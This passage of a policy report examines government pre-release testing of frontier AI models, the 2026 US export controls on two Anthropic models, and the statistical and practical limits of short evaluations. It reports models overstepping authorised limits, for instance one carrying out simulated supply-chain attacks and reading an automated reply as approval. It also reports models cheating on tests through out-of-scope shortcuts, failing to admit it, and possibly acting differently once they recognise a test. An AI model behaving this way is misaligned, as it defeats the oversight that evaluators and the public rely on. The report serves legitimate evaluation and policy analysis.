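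Compulsory approval makes sense only if the tests are reliable enough to base legal decisions on. When testing is voluntary, a developer can treat an unreliable result as advice. A regulator who blocked a launch because of the same result might cost the company a great deal for no benefit, and one who approved a dangerous model would give it official endorsement. After its first year, AISI itself thought the science was too young to certify any system as safe. This is the best argument against compulsory approval, ahead of the concern that it would stifle innovation.

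An Act would also take time to draft and bring into force, and Ludlam and colleagues doubt that one body covering every sector would have the specialist knowledge it needed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that regulation will have to become more flexible. The committee would give the enforcement powers to a new regulator and leave AISI to concentrate on the science. That might preserve some of AISI's good relations with developers, though engineers may speak less freely if they expect a regulator to act on what they say.

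Doubts about the science of testing are a much stronger argument against requiring models to pass a test than against requiring developers to submit them for one. A law that only required developers to hand over a model, with enough time and information for testers to examine it, would not depend on the results being conclusive. But developers could still ignore the results, which is half of what advocates of mandatory testing object to.

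### Four disputes of fact

This disagreement is partly about questions of value, such as how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk and whether a company or an elected government should decide. Test results cannot settle those questions, but the three positions also depend on four matters of fact.

One question is whether developers give adequate access when no law compels them. A law would mainly guard against developers changing their minds if they already reliably hand over their most dangerous models, with the safeguards removed and ample time for testing. But if they do so only when it is convenient, the main argument for keeping testing voluntary fails.

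People also disagree about what tests can detect. Poor tests would be the most serious problem for anyone who wants a regulator to approve models, but they would also make voluntary testing less reassuring. More access would help only if it let testers find what they now miss.

Another question is how much harm arises outside the testing window, either while a company uses a model privately or after it releases or changes one. Gottheimer's bill would cover the period before release and substantial modifications afterwards, but the Commons committee also wants controls during development. If most of the danger comes from internal use, a compulsory test shortly before launch could miss it just as a voluntary one would.

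The remaining dispute is whether anyone should trust tests that the government conducts in secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a benchmark could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. Liu worries that secrecy also hides the testers' own mistakes. A law that gave the NSA more power over developers would not make those mistakes easier to find unless there were also some outside check.

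## Whether developers give access when no law compels them

In April 2024, almost six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that several leading developers had still not let the British institute test their models before release. No company had promised at the summit to submit any particular model, so it was hard to show that any had broken its word. Access improved within months, and by the end of the year the British and American institutes had tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

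The next public dispute concerned Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments because it had published so little about the model's safety at launch. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI was among the outsiders who had checked the model. A check made after launch is much less useful than one made before, because it cannot affect the decision to release.

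By the spring of 2026, AISI had better access than its counterparts in the European Union. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, while Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, could discuss the model with the company but not test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini. Developers still supplied models for testing, presumably because they valued either the findings or their relationship with the institute.

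### The June export controls

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

The US and UK governments both had access to the models before release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. A government minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release.

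Three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

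| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Lutnick's letter arrives at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 23 June | A customer with employees in Canada sues to overturn the order |
| 26 June | A second letter lets "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models |
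| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide; Mythos 5 is available to a set of US organisations |

The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and users got access the day after they ended. A few American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 sooner, but at the start of July Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its other partners, including those abroad.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers prompted the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but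 anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked who did such evaluations, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if officials thought that even a narrow gap in strong safeguards was too dangerous in a model of this kind, but the government has not published an assessment explaining its reasoning.

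### A doubtful legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the export control bureau sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect immediately. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said they did not have to approve this kind of letter and that no interagency review had taken place.

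The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported ability to attack software gives some factual basis for finding such a risk. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for applying it to every foreign person.

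More basically, using a model over the internet may not count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But the rules require a "release" of the technology, which has usually meant handing over something like source code. Someone who sends Fable a prompt gets an answer but never sees the model's parameters or code. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the bureau the power over remote access that the letter assumed it already had.

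The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a vast number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained of this. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is unlikely to succeed, because the rules on disclosures to foreigners exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a model's answers are unlikely to count as a controlled release just because they can be used for distillation.

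Anthropic complied on the evening it received the letter and got its models back by negotiating. A company can doubt that an order is lawful and still decide that its business can't withstand a long court case. The order's legal weakness therefore did little to reduce the government's power in practice, at least for 18 days.

### The terms of return

In a letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, Lutnick gave three commitments by Anthropic as the reason for lifting the controls. According to DW, the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the export control bureau had also revised its estimate of the risk that the models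 would fall into the wrong hands.

Anthropic had also changed Fable's safeguards by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, which inconveniences programmers who had no part in the dispute.

In the same announcement, Anthropic offered the government expanded early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Officials would receive both the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic's technical staff would work with them during the tests. The company also promised computing power for government research and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. A law on access might require much the same, but it would also apply to Anthropic's competitors and set out what happens if the parties disagree about whether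 a company has complied.

### What "voluntary" means when the state holds such a lever

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still under export control. The White House asked it to limit the release to a small number of government-approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Mayer Brown quotes an unnamed developer, evidently OpenAI, as saying on 26 June that it had previewed its next models to the government and would first release them to partners whose names it had shared with officials. The developer called this a "short-term step". OpenAI also said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

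Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the wider launch followed on 9 July, after the government had worked closely with OpenAI. On 21 July Google said it had also given the government access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release. Both companies were cooperating before the White House finished the voluntary framework in August.

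None of this breached section 3 of the executive order, which does not authorise any mandatory licence. But ten days after the president signed the order, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing a licence requirement under other laws. When a member of Congress asked Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. A developer can still refuse to share its model, but it has to consider the possible consequences.

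Some of the cooperation had causes other than fear. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first testing agreements in August 2024, almost two years before anyone used export controls in this way, and Anthropic had shared Fable with government testers before it received the letter. The staged launch of GPT-5.6 looks more like a result of pressure, because OpenAI accepted a limit on its customers though it said publicly that it disliked the arrangement. Outsiders cannot tell how much of Google's early sharing in July was habit and how much was caution.

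The June episode is also an awkward example of a threat that makes companies cooperate, because Anthropic had already let officials test its safeguards when the government used its power against it, and it still lost both models. Another developer might conclude that early access offers no protection. It might equally decide to involve officials more closely, so that they hear about a weakness from the developer before a rival reports it. The terms of Fable's return point towards the second course, since Anthropic got its models back by promising more access.

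The main advantage of acting by private letter is speed. If a flaw in a model's safeguards gave attackers a powerful new weapon, a public procedure lasting several months would be too slow to help. However, outsiders cannot tell what the standard is. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the administration was making major policy through letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied to everyone. Some Republicans on the committee also doubted whether the bureau was using its resources well. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", although he expected further rules on frontier models.

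Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the June order fell short of this. It also warned that if a single narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a new model. That is probably an exaggeration, but Anthropic was right that the industry had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct.

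The American scheme is therefore voluntary in that nobody can punish a company merely for declining a test. But a large developer with foreign customers is negotiating with a government that can cut it off from most of its market overnight. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the letter may be only the first such measure.

### Britain's missing model

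The British government has no comparable power over American developers, and in September it learned how much its access depended on the US government. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only and did not give AISI access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations had access. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist, and Anthropic gave no explanation at first.

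In the Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the report. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

AISI was more direct in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", as quoted in ANI's *Build machines that serve us*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that its relationships let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". Focusing on such models is a sensible way to use a small staff, since a minor update may not need a full evaluation, but AISI could not know for certain that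 Mythos 5.1 was a minor update without testing it.

A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* says Politico relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

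If so, the policy had not previously kept AISI from testing models before launch. AISI had access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before 9 June, and to GPT-6 Astra after that. The administration may have reviewed those models first and then let the companies share them, in which case the September request concerned only the order of review. Even then, a long American review could leave AISI unable to test a model until it was already on sale.

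enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story, explains that the request made the companies choose between refusing an institute they had worked with for years and displeasing the White House. It also quotes Anthropic's launch announcement for Mythos 5.1, in which the company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible. This suggests that Anthropic was willing to share the model more widely and was waiting for Washington, although the company declined to comment on Politico's report.

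### What ministers confirmed

AISI's letter confirms that it had no access to Mythos 5.1. The evidence for the White House request is weaker but still good. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg. It is much less certain that the institute lost access to new models in general. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss, but Infosecurity Magazine states as fact that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testing bodies outside the United States. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes the news as Anthropic's second refusal within a month, but the other accounts name only Mythos 5.1 as withheld.

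On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said that ministers had spent several weeks talking to the US government and the developers to "retain" access. By saying "retain", he avoided admitting that Britain had lost any access.

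Gemini 4 Argon belongs to Google, while the reported request named OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's access to Argon therefore did not prove that the other two companies had resumed sharing. Narayan did not list the remaining models, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. He told reporters he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation, but also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

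The press reported the request and, 17 days later, its reversal. That gap only roughly indicates how long any interruption lasted, because neither report gives the date of the decision and AISI had lacked access to Mythos 5.1 from 1 September.

The evidence that OpenAI continued to cooperate is firmer. On 1 December AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest simulated cyber attack. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute ran the test without the safeguards that usually stop a model from helping attackers. The public version would not have allowed this, so OpenAI was apparently still giving AISI the kind of access that matters most for measuring dangerous abilities.

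### How far the record supports voluntary access

The largest American developers usually take part in voluntary testing. Since late 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each given at least one government early access to important models, and they continued to do so through a year of public quarrels. The clearest refusal to give Britain access was over Mythos 5.1, and in that case the developer seems to have been following its own government's wishes. Participation has been better than critics of voluntary schemes might have predicted in April 2024.

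The public record probably makes participation look more complete than it is. Companies and ministers announce access when it reflects well on them, but a refusal may become public only if someone tells a journalist or a committee asks about it. The British government names only some of the models it tests. In the United States, CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), so the public would struggle to notice if a company stopped sending it models. The evidence also comes mainly from a few companies that have dealt with government testers for years. Meta, for instance, was not among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May.

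The number of models AISI has received also doesn't show whether its access is adequate. Fable 5's safeguards underwent thousands of hours of attacks before launch, while AISI had only days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, yet both count as early access. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. She asked two questions that a count of models can't settle: how confident he was that developers' own pre-release tests were robust enough, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

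The weakest part of the British arrangement is that a third party can interrupt it. AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 despite its friendly relations with Anthropic, and American officials could make a similar request again for reasons unrelated to British safety. AISI could then still test open-weight models after their release, but these are somewhat behind closed ones. Its own research, summarised on its website, found that two leading open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. British testers who had to rely on open models could therefore learn what the newest American systems can do up to seven months late.

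## What a test of a few weeks can and cannot detect

The largest American developers usually hand over their models early, so the value of voluntary testing depends heavily on what testers can learn in the time they get. AISI and CAISI have published enough results to give a fair idea of this. Their testers have found dangerous abilities and faulty products, and developers have fixed some of the faults. Establishing that a model is safe is much harder, and more cooperative developers or stricter laws would only partly remove the difficulty.

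### What the institutes have found

AISI's best-known results come from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must attack from beginning to end without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours for it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

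By May AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before.

Both networks were easy targets because they had no defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

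AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, and published the first results on 1 December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with automated protection on individual machines, a separate workstation for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic. The designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

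AISI also studies what models do without being asked. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, it gave the model simulated security work, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off and limits on which systems the model could touch. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack against simulated targets outside those limits, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to spell out the limits, Astra still occasionally attacked.

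Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The 29.2% may therefore depend partly on that reply, and a flat refusal might have produced a lower figure.

The best-documented fixes concern ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in it. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the systems the agent could access and impersonate its user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. Over the same summer, AISI tested the safeguards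 against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in the product, in how OpenAI enforced its policies and in how it trained its classifiers.

OpenAI wrote this account and had reason to show the partnership at its best, but the details are specific and some are unflattering. They also complicate the case for testing before release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its staff understand the design, but it attacked the system after the launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is dated 17 July, so the flaws were probably in a product that customers were already using. The pre-launch fixes came from other work. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers recruited by OpenAI submitted 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded the company's risk thresholds, and that engineers used the findings to make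 these fixes.

The UK government said in December 2025 that every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way, although finding a universal jailbreak took several hours on a newer model, compared with minutes on its predecessor.

### Finding a danger and showing that there is none

In all these cases, testers saw a model or product do something it should not have been able or willing to do. Such a finding is hard to dispute. A model that completes a simulated attack unaided in even one of ten attempts has the skill to do it.

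A model that fails a test may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of computing time, had poor tools, refused the task, hidden its ability or failed by chance. Testers have to rule out these other explanations before they can report that the model is unable to do something.

Developers make a claim of absence when they say a model is safe to release. The formal version is a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. In November 2024 AISI published a template for the simplest kind, an argument from inability. For hacking, testers might identify the skills needed for a serious attack on a power company, then set easier tasks that need the same skills. If the model failed these tasks even with good tools and plenty of computing time, testers would conclude that it could not carry out the attack either.

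That argument was reasonable for hacking when the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, which AISI says was the case two years before it tested Mythos Preview. It no longer works for the strongest models. Their developers have to argue instead that safeguards will stop malicious users and that the model will not attack anyone on its own. Both claims cover everything the model will do for all its users, but testers have to judge them from a sample of its behaviour.

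A test that finds no universal jailbreak does not rule out narrower weaknesses that matter to officials. Testers found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch, and the technique from Amazon that led to the June export controls did not prove them wrong, because it was a narrow one.

### Why a weak result is only a lower bound

A model working on a long task writes out its reasoning, tries commands, reads the results and tries again. All of this uses tokens, the pieces of text that models process, so testers have to set a limit. On The Last Ones, AISI's limit was 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps within it. The model was still improving as it approached the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

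For shorter tasks, AISI uses a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. This makes the newest models look weaker than they are. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and also solved the sixth on every attempt without it.

The 2.5-million-token limit can also distort the apparent speed of progress. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. At 80% reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The February estimate is fairly robust, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and METR's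 separate data on software tasks imply a similar pace. But both AISI estimates assume the token limit, and AISI later found that raising such limits changes both how capable each model looks and how fast the frontier appears to move.

Besides a budget, elicitation requires a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and keeps track of its work. AISI used a simple one for its time horizons. Help Net Security notes that a better scaffold, more computing time or a human steering the model could have improved the Zero Energy results, and that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A criminal group that spent months refining its tools for one kind of target might well get more out of a model than a government team with many things to test. The group would not need a large budget either, since a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a dozen came to about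 $2,000.

AISI called the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. That seems right for the models' skill at solving new problems, but less clearly so for the danger to a real company, because parts of the test made the attack easier. A faulty router setting let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, though the models still had no passwords. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and nobody was watching the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre as saying the results did not prove that AI could "reliably compromise any hardened organization today".

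Cheating can inflate a score too. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried it, by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut to the goal. The models did not reliably admit to this when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. A tester who looked only at the final score might credit a model with a skill when it had exploited a flaw in the test. The remedy is to study the record of each run, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, far too many for staff to check by hand. AISI has released Transect, software to help evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to read closely.

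### What a handful of runs can show

Models do not behave identically each time, so testers repeat a task and count successes. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% if every run had the same chance of success. If that chance were 7%, the model would finish three or more runs in about one of every 40 sets of ten. If it were 65%, the model would finish three or fewer about as rarely. The table gives the confidence intervals for AISI's main results.

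| Range and model | Runs finished | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (earlier version) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The first two intervals overlap a great deal. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a gap of three or more successes in either direction about 26% of the time. The later version probably was better, because it also finished Cooling Tower and did better on other tests, but the rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of that.

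This matters little for deciding whether the danger exists, since a success rate of 7% would be enough for an attacker who can try again. The statistics become a serious problem when testers look for something rare and find nothing.

If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance that it behaves well in all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 runs, this chance is above 5% for any *p* below about 3%, so testers who see no misbehaviour in 100 runs still cannot rule out that the model misbehaves in about one run in 33. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate they cannot rule out is three divided by the number of runs. The same formula gives the number of runs testers need for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once.

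| How often the behaviour occurs | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | 29 |
| 1 run in 100 | 299 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If customers gave a model a million tasks a day, a behaviour that occurred once in 10,000 tasks would cause about 100 incidents daily. Few outside tests are nearly large enough to detect it reliably. When AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one, it used seven models and 122 runs in total, which would have had about a 1% chance of showing such a behaviour even once. Thirty thousand runs as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy would cost about $5 million, half of CAISI's annual budget. To finish them within the US framework's 30 days, testers would have to run more than 600 copies of the model continuously.

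Developers can test at this scale more easily. OpenAI describes a simulation for GPT-6 Astra that used more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool. If the model misbehaved in none of them, that would rule out a misbehavior rate above roughly one in 18,000, assuming the tasks are independent and resemble those the model will be given after release. The effective sample is much smaller than 54,000 if thousands of the tasks are near copies of one another or if none is likely to prompt misbehavior.

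Test results on whether Astra, the new model, stays within authorised limits depend heavily on the choice of task. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI found the opposite order, with Astra at 29.2% and Sol at 6.3%. These results can both be accurate because they describe different situations. Someone who saw only one set would not know that the other ranked the models differently, and more runs of the same test would have narrowed the interval around its figure without revealing the disagreement.

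Testers can also avoid the need for enormous samples by choosing which situation to test. AISI based its situation on earlier incidents, and in almost a third of runs it found a behaviour that might be very rare in ordinary use. At that rate, a few dozen runs are plenty to detect it. But testers have to know roughly what they are looking for. Help Net Security reports that AISI called the detection of new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question".

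### What a deadline cuts short

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its launch, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. Twelve runs of that length would take about 185 hours one after another, and four days have only 96, so AISI must have run several at once.

Testers can complete more runs by doing them in parallel, but they can't then learn from one run before designing the next. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours. In four days, a tester who saw something odd in a run that long would have time to change the set-up and try again only once. Studies of human beginners take weeks however many computers the institute has.

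Time mattered in the ChatGPT Agent case too. CAISI's staff first thought that the product's design made the two flaws useless to an attacker, and realised they were wrong only after further analysis. A team with a launch date two days away might have recorded the flaws as harmless. AISI's work on biological safeguards ran from May into August, with roughly weekly meetings, so that it could attack each improved version. OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaborations can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations".

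Testers can at least use limited time better. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps repeating a test while the result is uncertain and stops once it is precise enough. This would free computing time for the results that are still uncertain, though someone still has to decide what to test.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test separates two models only if at least one of them can fail it. AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks includes only six that it expects to take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the low token limit, so AISI could say that the model's time horizon was long but could not put a reliable upper limit on it. The human times for these six tasks are also uncertain. Experts completed over a third of the whole set under timed conditions, but AISI has few timings for the longest six and relies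 mostly on estimates.

This kind of saturation confused the public debate about Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Some people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated because GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several hacking benchmarks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that both models were close to the maximum score on many of those benchmarks. Epoch combined about 15 of them, including newer and harder ones, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

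The highest achievable score can also be lower than 100%. Epoch judged that about 5% of the tasks on one benchmark were described too vaguely for any model to solve fairly, so a score of 95% was effectively perfect. Someone unaware of this might think that a model scoring 95% still had weaknesses.

Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Companies with early access reported far more serious flaws that April and May than in 2025, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to search for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Counts of real-world discoveries therefore have a version of the elicitation problem, because they depend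 on effort as well as ability.

Replacing a saturated test takes time. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the target. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models solved it the first time AISI used it. Testers need new ranges ready before a model arrives, because none of the access periods described so far is long enough to build one. Officials who rely on a fixed threshold, including the NSA's classified one, also need to keep their tasks hard.

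Some tests are still too hard for the newest models. The security firm Irregular has models attack current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with no planted flaw. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did much better than its predecessor on the easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none of the "Elite" ones. The same model solved the hardest British range in every completed run. We can therefore infer little from labels such as "hardest" and "elite" alone about which real targets a model could break into.

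The problem is worse in biology. The UK government reported in December 2025 that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, so testers learn little from another correct answer on such a test. They would learn more by watching beginners try the laboratory work with a model's help, but such a study is difficult to do in a short access period.

### Models that recognise a test

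Test environments contain clues that they are tests. A simulated company may have no history, its employees may never reply, or its files may all date from the same afternoon. A model that notices these clues may behave differently from how it would in real use, and testers cannot be sure in which direction. It might behave better because its training rewarded good conduct in situations that looked like tests, or worse because it assumes the targets are not real.

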